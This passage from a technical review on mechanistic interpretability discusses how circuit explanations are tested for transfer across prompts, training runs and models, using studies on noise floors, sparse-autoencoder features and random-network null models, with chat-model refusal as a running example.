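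How finely the circuits are described can't alone explain Mahale's results, however, because circuits of the same size disagreed 27% of the time even when described only by layer. Comparing the two studies properly would require testing only the accurate circuits from the seven-choice study, all on the same set of prompts.

### How large a drop counts as a failure?

A circuit will rarely score the same on two datasets, so a transfer test needs a rule for how large a difference must be to matter. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) bases its rule on a noise floor, an estimate of how much a score varies by chance.

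They created 32 variants of four tasks by changing the number of items, the wording or the kind of label. In one task, entity binding, the model reads which object is in each box and then must name the object in one of them. Some variants list more items, and others identify the boxes by colour. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each circuit contained the 5% of connections with the highest EAP-IG scores, calculated from 600 prompts.

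Let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the circuit found on variant *i*, *D*<sub>j</sub> the 200 test prompts for variant *j*, and *f* the normalised faithfulness score defined at the start. The shortfall when *C*<sub>i</sub> runs on variant *j* is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

To find a variant's noise floor, the researchers:

1. Drew two bootstrap samples from its test prompts.
2. Measured the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on each, and took the absolute difference.
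3. Repeated this 2,000 times, and took the 95th percentile of the differences.

A transfer fails if the shortfall is greater than the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

For example, one variant of indirect object identification replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". On these letter prompts in GPT-2, the circuit found on letters had a faithfulness of 83%, and the circuit found on names had 56%. This shortfall of 27 points is far above the floor of 4. On the name prompts, the letter circuit fell short of the name circuit by 12.7 points, so neither circuit transferred to the other's prompts.

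The table shows the results for all 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Both directions transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues treat only the seven two-way failures as strong evidence of different mechanisms. Three were between names and letters, one in each model. Another was between prompts with three people and prompts with an added sentence. The remaining three came from entity binding and depended on which item in a list of eight the prompt asked about. One-way transfer could mean that one variant's mechanism includes all of the other's and more, or that the two mechanisms partly overlap.

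Sequence completion, the task most like copying, always transferred in both directions, which is consistent with phantom specialisation. The entity-binding variants change more than word frequency, and a model could quite plausibly use different methods to find the first and last items in a list.

Structural overlap between circuits poorly predicted whether they transferred. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Circuits found on separate halves of the same variant scored only 0.58.

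### When the noise floor fails

The researchers excluded one further pair, on entity binding with coloured boxes in Qwen, because its noise floor was about 122 points. Faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the difference between the full model's score and the score with every component replaced, and for these prompts the two scores were almost equal.

Suppose the full model scores 0.3 and the fully replaced model scores 0.2. A circuit that scores 0.25 has a faithfulness of 50%, and one that scores 0.45 has a faithfulness of 250%. In Qwen, the circuit found on lettered boxes had a faithfulness of 249% on coloured boxes, and the circuit found on coloured boxes had 57%.

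With a floor of 122 points, almost no circuit could fail the test, so counting this pair as a successful transfer would have been misleading. The floor for one entity-binding variant was 21.9 points, which is less extreme but still high enough to make a pass weaker evidence.

The floor also leaves out an important source of noise, because it resamples the test prompts but keeps the circuit fixed. It doesn't measure how much faithfulness would change if the researchers repeated the circuit search on new prompts from the same variant.

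This could matter a lot in GPT-2. A circuit found only on prompts that mention the subject's name first had a faithfulness of 77% on the letter prompts, 6 points below the letter circuit. The name circuit that fell short by 27 points was found on a mixture of such prompts and ones with the names in the other order, so that failure depends heavily on which name prompts the researchers used. There is probably still some real difference, because the letter circuit had a faithfulness of 62% on the subject-first prompts, compared with 85% for the circuit found on those prompts. A better floor would include repeated searches, as the copying study did.

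Successful transfer can be misleading too, because one circuit can work on two datasets without the model using one mechanism for both. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama using an equal mix of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts. This circuit had a faithfulness of 92% on arithmetic and 70% on entity binding. The circuit for arithmetic alone had −17% on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding alone had 12% on arithmetic. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of these separate circuits, so it had apparently combined two mechanisms. This didn't happen with every search method.

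### Intervening on both circuits

Comparing circuits' structure shows whether two searches selected the same connections, but even identical circuits can work differently, because the same head may carry different information on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues, who found this for indirect object identification.

Functional comparison shows whether each circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the other's data when the rest of the model is overwritten, but not which connections the intact model relies on.

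To find that out, a researcher can start from the intact model and remove the connections that the two circuits don't share. For refusal, this would mean three tests: removing the connections found only in the question circuit, removing those found only in the story circuit, and removing both sets.

| Explanation | Remove question-only connections | Remove story-only connections | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
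| Sampling noise | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Redundant parts | Little change | Little change | Fewer refusals of both kinds |
| Too fine a grain | Somewhat fewer refusals of both kinds | Somewhat fewer refusals of both kinds | Fewer still |
| Different mechanisms | Fewer refusals of questions only | Fewer refusals of stories only | Fewer refusals of both kinds |

Bayat Makou and colleagues did something similar by removing attention heads and MLP blocks from their small control models. They didn't do this for the frequency bands, and they acknowledge that only targeted removal of several circuits could show whether the Pythia models contain multiple independent pathways.

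They did remove each copying circuit on its own, which reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. A model with a completely separate backup circuit should have kept copying, so the redundancy more likely consists of interchangeable parts around a shared core.

This kind of test has the usual weaknesses of ablation, since other heads may compensate for the missing ones and the replacement values can change the result. Repeating the three tests with more than one kind of replacement value would be sensible.

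## Does the explanation hold for new inputs, new training runs and new models?

Suppose a researcher finds an attention head in a chat model that detects harmful requests, and removing it stops the model from refusing them. It is easy to slide from this finding to any of three broader claims:

- **New inputs.** The same head also makes this model refuse requests in Welsh, or requests hidden inside a story.
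- **New training runs.** If the developer trained the same design again on the same data, starting from different random weights, the new model would also refuse by means of such a head.
- **New models.** Larger models, and models from other companies, refuse in this way too.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, testing the head on thousands of Welsh prompts would not show whether the explanation holds for a second training run. The invariance and circuit-transfer tests in earlier sections mostly concern new inputs to a single model.

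### Simplified models on unfamiliar brackets

Researchers have no general way to ensure that an explanation holds for unfamiliar inputs, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this as an unsolved problem. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, gave an early demonstration of how explanations fail on such inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The model had to close each bracket with the right type, even when the opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

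The trained models seemed to use an algorithm that a person can follow. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second attends to the most recent unmatched bracket at that depth. To test what the second layer requires for this, Friedman and colleagues simplified its keys and queries, the vectors that determine which earlier positions a head attends to. They kept only the few directions that captured most of the variation in 1,000 training sequences.

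With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

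Another simplification, which forced each position to attend only to the earlier position with the highest score, made the opposite error. It matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on strings with deeper nesting, where the original got about 75% right. For refusal, this would be the more dangerous mistake, because the explanation would predict refusals that don't happen.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of code. They trained these models on Java functions with up to three levels of nesting, then tested them on deeper Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps tended to be larger when a prediction depended on using one feature precisely, and smaller when several nearby clues contributed.

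A direction that hardly varies in the training data can still matter on other inputs. If every prompt in a refusal study is a direct question, the activations that track who is speaking may barely change, and a simplification would discard them. Those activations could be essential when a user asks for the same information through a fictional character.

### Predicting which answers will be wrong

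*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing how a model solves familiar prompts helps predict which of its answers to unfamiliar prompts are correct.

In PriceTag, one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier researchers had found that an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables fits this task, one for whether the price is above the lower bound and one for whether it is below the upper bound. Huang and colleagues located these variables with distributed alignment search on familiar prompts. They then made the prompts unfamiliar, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

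Their main method, counterfactual simulation, scores each answer as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, and record the activations that represent a variable *V* of the algorithm.
2. Take *k* familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and rerun each with those activations swapped in.
3. Count how often the output is the one the algorithm predicts for that value of *V*.

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\tau(y^{\text{inv}}_i) = \tau(y^{\text{cf}}_i)\big]$$

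Here *y*<sup>inv</sup> is the output after the swap, *y*<sup>cf</sup> is the predicted output, and τ extracts the answer from the text. If the algorithm has only one intermediate variable, the predicted output is the model's own answer to the new prompt.

Suppose the variable is perceived harm, and the model refuses a request in Welsh. We swap the perceived-harm activations from that request into ten English prompts. If the model refuses nine of them, the score is 0.9 and we predict that the Welsh refusal was correct. If it refuses only three, something other than perceived harm probably caused the Welsh refusal. For example, the model might refuse anything it can't read.

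This method can give a high score even when the model's response was wrong. If the model misreads a Welsh request for poison as a harmless question, and represents that mistake clearly, the swapped activations will make it answer the English prompts too. Huang and colleagues found a related problem in some early layers, where representations had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

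Their other method, value probing, takes less compute because it needs no extra runs. It trains a linear classifier to tell the variable's values apart on familiar prompts, then uses the classifier's confidence on the new prompt as the score. Confidence should be low if the new activations lie between the known values or outside the region they occupy.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides PriceTag, they used indirect object identification (IOI), factual recall (RAVEL), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and instruction following (UnlearnHP). Each task had two unfamiliar versions, selected because the model's accuracy dropped on them. They compared their methods with the model's confidence in its own answer, and with probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers.

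The table gives the AUC-ROC (roughly, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one) for six of the ten unfamiliar settings. For confidence, it shows the best of the four versions tested.

| Unfamiliar setting | Model's confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
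| IOI, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings. On average, it beat earlier baselines by 13.84% (apparently percentage points). Value probing was much less reliable.

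On ordinary PriceTag prompts, the probe on the last token scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.955 against 0.907). With a different currency, the probe scored lower (0.627 against 0.856).

Training the same kind of probe on the activations that represent the causal variable raised its score on IOI in a different language from 0.607 to 0.806. Only the probe's location changed, so this is good evidence that part of the advantage comes from locating the variable.

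The nearly perfect IOI score should be read more cautiously. The algorithm's variable is the position of the correct name, and Huang and colleagues say its expected value can come from either the prompt or the model's answer. Anyone who works it out from the prompt already knows the right answer, which would make the prediction much less impressive.

Both methods also depend on what researchers already know. Distributed alignment search can miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly. Researchers must also supply the algorithm in advance, and nobody has a verified one for refusal. Huang and colleagues reply that a partial explanation can be enough. For MMLU, they used only the multiple-choice format that all the questions share. On familiar prompts, however, this did no better than the model's own confidence.

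Locations with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted correctness better on familiar prompts, until IIA approached 1. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that if two locations for a variable have similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

Counterfactual simulation predicts errors by detecting prompts on which the familiar mechanism stops working properly, so these results don't show that the mechanism keeps working on unfamiliar prompts. An explanation that covered only half of the new prompts could still help an engineer predict errors if the model was usually wrong on the other half. If the model instead used a second, equally reliable mechanism on those prompts, the method would raise false alarms.

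### What counts as the same mechanism in another model?

Comparing mechanisms across models is harder because their parts can't be matched by position. The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 2 in layer 3 to do the same job in two different models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which mechanisms in different models might correspond. The examples below apply these axes to refusal.

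| Axis | What the models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Every model has heads that detect harmful requests |
| Positional | Where it is | These heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | When it forms in training | They appear after about the same number of training examples |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | They are in the layer just after the heads that identify the victim |
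| Configurational | The geometry of its weights or activations | Their weights occupy the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott regards shared function as the minimum for saying that two models have the same circuit. Agreement on the other axes strengthens the case but isn't required. For example, induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, have the same function in models of many sizes. They also form at similar times, work with the same kind of partner head and tend to occupy similar relative positions.

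Trott suggests that functions close to the model's basic task of predicting the next token are more likely to generalise than functions defined by abstract human concepts. By this standard, refusal is less likely to generalise, because companies usually add it late in training, with different data and different policies about what to refuse.

### The same timing but a different layer

To test the framework, Trott studied "1-back" heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. Researchers have released nine additional training runs of several Pythia models. Each run uses a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Trott examined these runs for the models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. For each head *h* and a sentence of *n* tokens, the score was

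$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1)$$

where *A*<sub>h</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the attention from token *i* to token *j*. A head with a score of 0.8 directs 80% of its attention to the previous token.

Strong 1-back attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. The curves for two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for runs of different sizes. In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' positions were less consistent between runs. In the smallest model, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

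Trott concludes that the heads are systematic in when they appear but not in where. The contrast is probably real, but the timing measurement is looser than the positional one. The timing curves follow whichever head has the highest score at each step, so they would match even if different heads were responsible. Any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will also correlate strongly. Layers 3 and 4 would both satisfy a similarly loose positional claim, such as that these heads form near the middle of the network.

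*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) found the same pattern in a more meaningful task. The word "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The study measured the distance between a model's representations of "lamb" in such sentences, and how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. It also looked for attention heads that attend from "lamb" to the word that determines its meaning.

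In the main version of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 did this. Disabling their attention hurt performance much more than disabling two other heads in the same layer. In all nine additional runs, performance and attention both changed sharply at similar points in training, with the largest increases in attention between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

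The developmental part of the explanation therefore generalised across training runs, but the head's exact layer varied. A researcher who studied only two runs would have had about an even chance of finding the head in the same layer both times.

It is less clear whether the function generalised. Rivière and Trott disabled heads only in the main versions of the models, so for the other runs they report attention patterns but not causal effects. The informative word also comes immediately before the noun in every original sentence, so an ordinary 1-back head would attend to it regardless of its meaning. Trott found 1-back heads in the same two layers, so the pattern that recurred across runs may partly be 1-back attention.

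When the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the main model still attended to "friendly", but the other switched mostly to "of". When the meaning depended on a verb instead of an adjective, as in "He swung the bat", different heads responded. An explanation can therefore appear to hold across training runs but fail on slightly different sentences in one of those runs.

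The results differed again in a larger model, Pythia-410M, where several heads were robust to both kinds of change. But disabling six of them had a very small effect on average, and no detectable effect in the best-performing layer. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads overlap with them in function.

Adding constraints to a network's design doesn't necessarily remove the variation in circuits between its trained versions. *FlyHack* (2026) reports tests on a model of the fly's visual system whose connections follow a map of a real fly's brain. The circuits that met the study's criterion still differed from one trained version of the model to another.

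### Following a mechanism through training

Most circuit studies examine one finished model. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should also study how a mechanism develops and check it in different training runs and settings. If an attention head causes a capability, the two should develop together, and changing when the head forms should change when the capability appears.

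Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax, and that their grammatical ability jumps afterwards. They then manipulated when the representation formed and confirmed that it led to the later jump. This is much stronger evidence than timing alone, because many things change at once early in training. In Pythia-14M models, for instance, the preference for "wooden beam" over "beam wooden" jumped at around the same steps as the handling of ambiguous words.

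Biderman and colleagues also describe a case in which studying a model's training overturned an interpretation. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class, which made them easy to interpret and seem like promising units of explanation. Later researchers found that these selective neurons harm performance and are left over from an early stage of training.

A mechanism's history can still mislead us about its role in the finished model. Induction heads form as models get better at learning from examples in the prompt, but models rely on these heads less as they memorise individual tasks. In the study of ambiguous words, some heads mattered early in training but later seemed to lose influence to others. We therefore have to intervene on the current model to explain its refusals, even if training data helps us choose which parts to test.

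Biderman and colleagues conclude that explanations should be abstract enough to stay the same across settings. They consider "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" too specific if the neuron's role changes between training runs. That is right for a general theory of language models, but an engineer editing one model needs to know which neuron to change, and a description that fits every training run doesn't identify it.

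### Fixing the prediction before the test

After seeing the results, researchers can usually find some axis on which two models agree. If the heads are in different layers, they may have formed at the same time, and if not, they may have the same neighbours. Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate that limits this freedom:

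1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and only then generate the test data. Test it on models that played no part in forming the hypothesis.
2. **Intervene.** Edit the weights or fix activations at chosen values, with suitable controls, and check whether larger changes have larger effects.
3. **Validate.** Test whether the claim about the mechanism holds outside the original conditions, without readjusting any settings.

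Bugaud tested a claim about Elman networks, a simple older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The claim concerned parts of this memory that don't vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, the registered prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97. At the cut-off chosen in advance, 97.8% of positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0% of the true cases. All 393 weight edits disrupted the mechanism as predicted, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

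The 13 rejected hypotheses are at least as informative as these successes. Bugaud set thresholds for all 15 candidates beforehand. If all 15 had been false, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 54%. A paper that reported only the hypotheses that passed would look convincing whether they were true or had passed by luck. Registering all the candidates lets readers see how many failed.

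The results provide little evidence about refusal in a large language model, because Elman networks are far simpler and a researcher can train hundreds of them with little compute. The procedure also tests claims about a population of models, so it can't directly confirm an explanation of a single one. But its first step doesn't require 300 models. Someone studying ambiguous words could examine four of the Pythia-14M runs, predict that the key head in the other five will be in layer 3 or 4, and specify how much performance should fall without that head.

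Such a study also needs enough tests to detect a failure. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proposes running a pilot experiment to estimate how many tests a claim will need, then registering the claim with that number, as in clinical trials.

### What a failure to transfer means

A claim about one model can be true even if no other model works that way. If a head in layer 3 helps the main version of Pythia-14M interpret "lamb", that remains true even if the corresponding head in another model is in layer 4. Rivière and Trott note that even simple biological networks can produce nearly indistinguishable activity through different mechanisms.

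A failure on new inputs to the same model is harder to interpret. Suppose the explanation is that perceived harm causes refusal, and a jailbreak gets the model to answer a harmful request. If the jailbreak reduced perceived harm, the explanation still holds. If perceived harm stayed high, the explanation is at least incomplete, because something can override the effect of perceived harm. If the model had been responding to violent words rather than perceived harm, the explanation was wrong even for the prompts that seemed to support it.

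Researchers could protect any explanation by narrowing its scope after each failure, so they should state the scope before testing it. *FlyHack* recommends naming the family of models, the type of intervention, the way of describing the circuit, and the particular trained network. For a refusal circuit, researchers should also state the range of prompts.

People often need local explanations, since a company that deploys a chat model is responsible for that model and not for language models in general. Trott considers the objection that generalisation would matter less if automated tools could explain each new model from scratch. He replies that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences. Generalisation also matters in practice, because circuit discovery depends so heavily on its settings that agreement with a related model would be a useful check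 on a new result.

General claims about models need a suitable sample of models, and they have the least evidence. Runs of one design with different seeds are close to a random sample, because they differ only by chance. Even so, if all nine runs tested share a mechanism, up to about 28% of the design's runs could still lack it (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/9</sup>).

Available open models are not a random sample of possible models. As Trott points out, organisations release them for particular research or commercial reasons. Many also share an architecture and much of their training text, so agreement among ten models is weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations. If each pair of models' results had a correlation of 0.5, averaging the results from all ten would be about as informative as averaging results from 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent models. Nobody knows the true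 correlation, and adding more models from the same few families would do little to reduce it.

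## When is stable structure not a mechanism?

An explanation can stay the same across prompts, languages or models and still not describe the mechanism. For example, a pair of variables in the earlier section passed the invariance test even though one of them, an apologetic tone, was an effect of refusal. This can happen in several other ways, which call for different checks.

### Features that recur but have little effect

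Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature that is active whenever a chat model refuses, whether the request is in English, Chinese or Arabic. It is tempting to conclude that the feature causes refusal in all three languages. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested this kind of inference on translation, using two small chat models from Google, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. They looked for features that make the model start translating, with a discovery method that Xinwei Wu and colleagues had developed for English prompts:

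1. Record which features are active at three positions in 98 translation prompts, such as the name of the target language. For each position, keep features that are active in more than 60% of cases with an average activation above 10, up to a maximum of 50.
2. Remove each feature and measure how the model's activations change at the last position. Keep the feature if at least 95% of the variation in these changes lies along one direction.

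They ran this search in four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either Chinese or English. Between 42 and 83 features passed in each setting for Gemma 2, and between 45 and 206 for Gemma 3. In each model, 22 features passed in all four settings (the identical number is a coincidence).

These features look like a translation mechanism that doesn't depend on the language. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues set each feature to zero or doubled it at the last token of the prompt, and had the model translate 862 new texts. If a feature starts translation, doubling it should improve the translations and setting it to zero should make them worse. For some of the features, the table shows the range of changes across the four settings in COMET score, an automatic measure of translation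 quality.

| Feature | Doubled | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, no. 5717 | +2.3 to +5.2 | −5.9 to −0.5 |
| Gemma 2, layer 8, no. 2024 | −0.6 to −0.1 | +0.3 to +0.6 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, no. 348 | −19.7 to −2.0 | −12.1 to +3.0 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, no. 2456 | +0.6 to +2.2 | −4.2 to −3.3 |
| Gemma 3, layer 19, no. 383 | +0.1 to +1.3 | −2.2 to −0.9 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, no. 273 | −6.4 to −1.4 | −19.7 to −10.5 |

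In Gemma 2, only feature 5717 had the expected pattern. Nguyen and colleagues then tested it in 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, drawn from English, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In all 23, doubling the feature helped and removing it hurt. Removing it on English-to-Chinese prompts raised the share of outputs that weren't translations from 35.6% to 52.9%. In one case, the model summarised a news article instead of translating it. Doubling the feature had no consistent effect on summarising texts or finding names in them, so it seems to be specific to translation.

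Gemma 3's feature 2456 also worked in most of the 23 settings, but it differs less from the other 21 features than the paper suggests. Six of the others changed the score in the expected direction in all four discovery settings, both when doubled and when removed, though by less than feature 2456 did. Translation clearly depends on feature 273, since removing it did far more damage than removing feature 2456. But doubling feature 273 also made translations worse, so it isn't a switch that starts translation.

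Nguyen and colleagues intervened on one feature at a time and acknowledge that the remaining features might have a joint effect. A feature that acts earlier in the prompt could also appear to have no effect, because they changed only the last token.

Many features passed because neither step of the search measures an effect on the translation. The first step finds associations, and the second removes a feature, which at the feature's own layer always subtracts some multiple of the same direction, whether or not that direction affects the translation. Requiring features to recur in all four settings was still a useful filter. Of the 20 Gemma 2 features that passed with English-to-Chinese prompts but not in all four settings, none improved translation by more than 0.65 points when doubled.

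A search for refusal features could go wrong in the same way, by finding features that respond to any instruction or to the end of the user's message. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that some directions controlling refusal work across languages, but that evidence comes from interventions.

### Stability produced by the attribution method

Attribution methods highlight the parts of an image that they identify as the basis for a classifier's decision. If the highlighted areas hardly move when the classifier is trained further, researchers may describe its explanations as stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found that the most stable network under one attribution method was not the most stable under another.

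They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. For each network, they compared the maps after 8 rounds of training, when the pretrained layers were still frozen, with the maps after 19 rounds, when those layers had also changed. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points. Otherwise, a map might have changed because the network had corrected a mistake.

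Of the two attribution methods, LayerCAM uses the gradient at each location in the image, while Grad-CAM++ gives each of the network's feature maps a single weight that depends on higher-order gradients. The table shows two measures of how similar the earlier and later attribution maps were. Overlap is the Jaccard index of the highlighted areas, and correlation compares the maps' intensity point by point.

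| Network | LayerCAM overlap | LayerCAM correlation | Grad-CAM++ overlap | Grad-CAM++ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 had the highest overlap when using LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 when using Grad-CAM++. The difference was especially large for COVID-19 images, where InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. All three networks were similarly accurate, so accuracy doesn't indicate these differences. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the combination of network and method.

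The choice of measure also matters, though the paper emphasises this less. ResNet50V2 is the most stable network by correlation under both methods, although its overlap is the lowest. This may be because overlap depends on how much of the image a map highlights. Two unrelated maps that each cover 80% of an image would have an expected overlap of about 0.64 / 0.96 = 0.67. If InceptionV3's maps are broad, they could overlap heavily even when their brightest points move.

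Elangovan and Ting describe DenseNet201 as robust because its overlap was nearly the same with both methods. But the two methods can have similar stability scores and still highlight different places. A low score isn't necessarily a fault either, because the later training changed the networks. If a network began to rely on a different part of the lungs, an accurate map would have to shift to that part.

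An explanation of refusal could be stable for reasons unrelated to how the model works. For example, a method that always highlighted the first noun of a request would give the same explanation however the developer retrained the model.

### Structure in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

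*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Many interpretability methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The unrestricted alignment maps discussed earlier are an extreme example. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, features from the random and trained models got similar automatic scores for how easy they were to describe, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of both about equally well.

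An autoencoder can find interpretable features in a random network because the text has structure even if the network doesn't. A random network turns "poison" and "feed" into different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "poison". The feature is easy to describe, but the network hasn't learned to use it. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered features the model computes with, and they recommend routine comparisons with random models.

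A null-model test makes this comparison formal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the following procedure:

1. Choose a score *T*, such as a circuit's faithfulness or a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the real network.
2. Make *B* random versions of the network, which keep its architecture but lack the learned computation.
3. Run the whole method again on each version, including any search or training, and record the score.
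4. Calculate the *p*-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The symbol # is the number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one. If 4 of 99 do, *p* = (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. The 1 added to the top and bottom of the fraction is the real network. If the real network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it would be in the top five 5% of the time.

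The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.01 with 99 random networks. That may not be small enough if a researcher tests many layers, since some could pass by luck. For 12 layers, a simple correction requires *p* ≤ 0.05/12 for each layer, so the researcher needs at least 239 random networks.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model. At every layer, linear probes trained on its activations distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on the same layer of 100 random BERTs. Probes for parts of speech outperformed those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

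The comparison measures how much the trained layers add, so these results don't show that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words before the first layer, and a random network passes some of it on.

Different null models therefore test different claims. In another experiment, researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. For the null model, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, and the real model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Comparing the probes with guessing would have credited the later layers with information that was mostly in the embeddings.

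For refusal, a fully random network would be a poor comparison because it can't write a sentence, so almost any refusal circuit would beat it. The same chat model before its safety training would be harder to beat. Another option is to keep the network and shuffle the labels that mark requests as harmful or harmless.

If the real network passes, we can reject the idea that its score is typical of the random ones, but the explanation could still be wrong. A probe for violent words would easily beat its random counterparts even if the model didn't use those words to decide whether to refuse. Two incompatible circuits could also both pass. The paper therefore describes correcting for dead salmons as a low bar, and recommends that researchers also report which explanations they can't distinguish.

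In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied stricter tests to six published circuits. They tested whether the circuits preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in them, and whether they contain anything unnecessary. The synthetic circuits, built into their models by hand, behaved as circuits should in theory. The circuits discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. A circuit could outperform every random network and still fail the last test if half of its connections were superfluous.

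### Reasoning traces with a similar shape

Descriptions of a model's written reasoning can also be stable. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns such reasoning into a graph. Each step gets a role, such as planning, inference or reflection, and labelled arrows show how steps relate, for example that one verifies another. The researchers annotated 31 texts by hand and used Gemini models to annotate 1,260 more. These came from five language models working on maths, science and debating questions.

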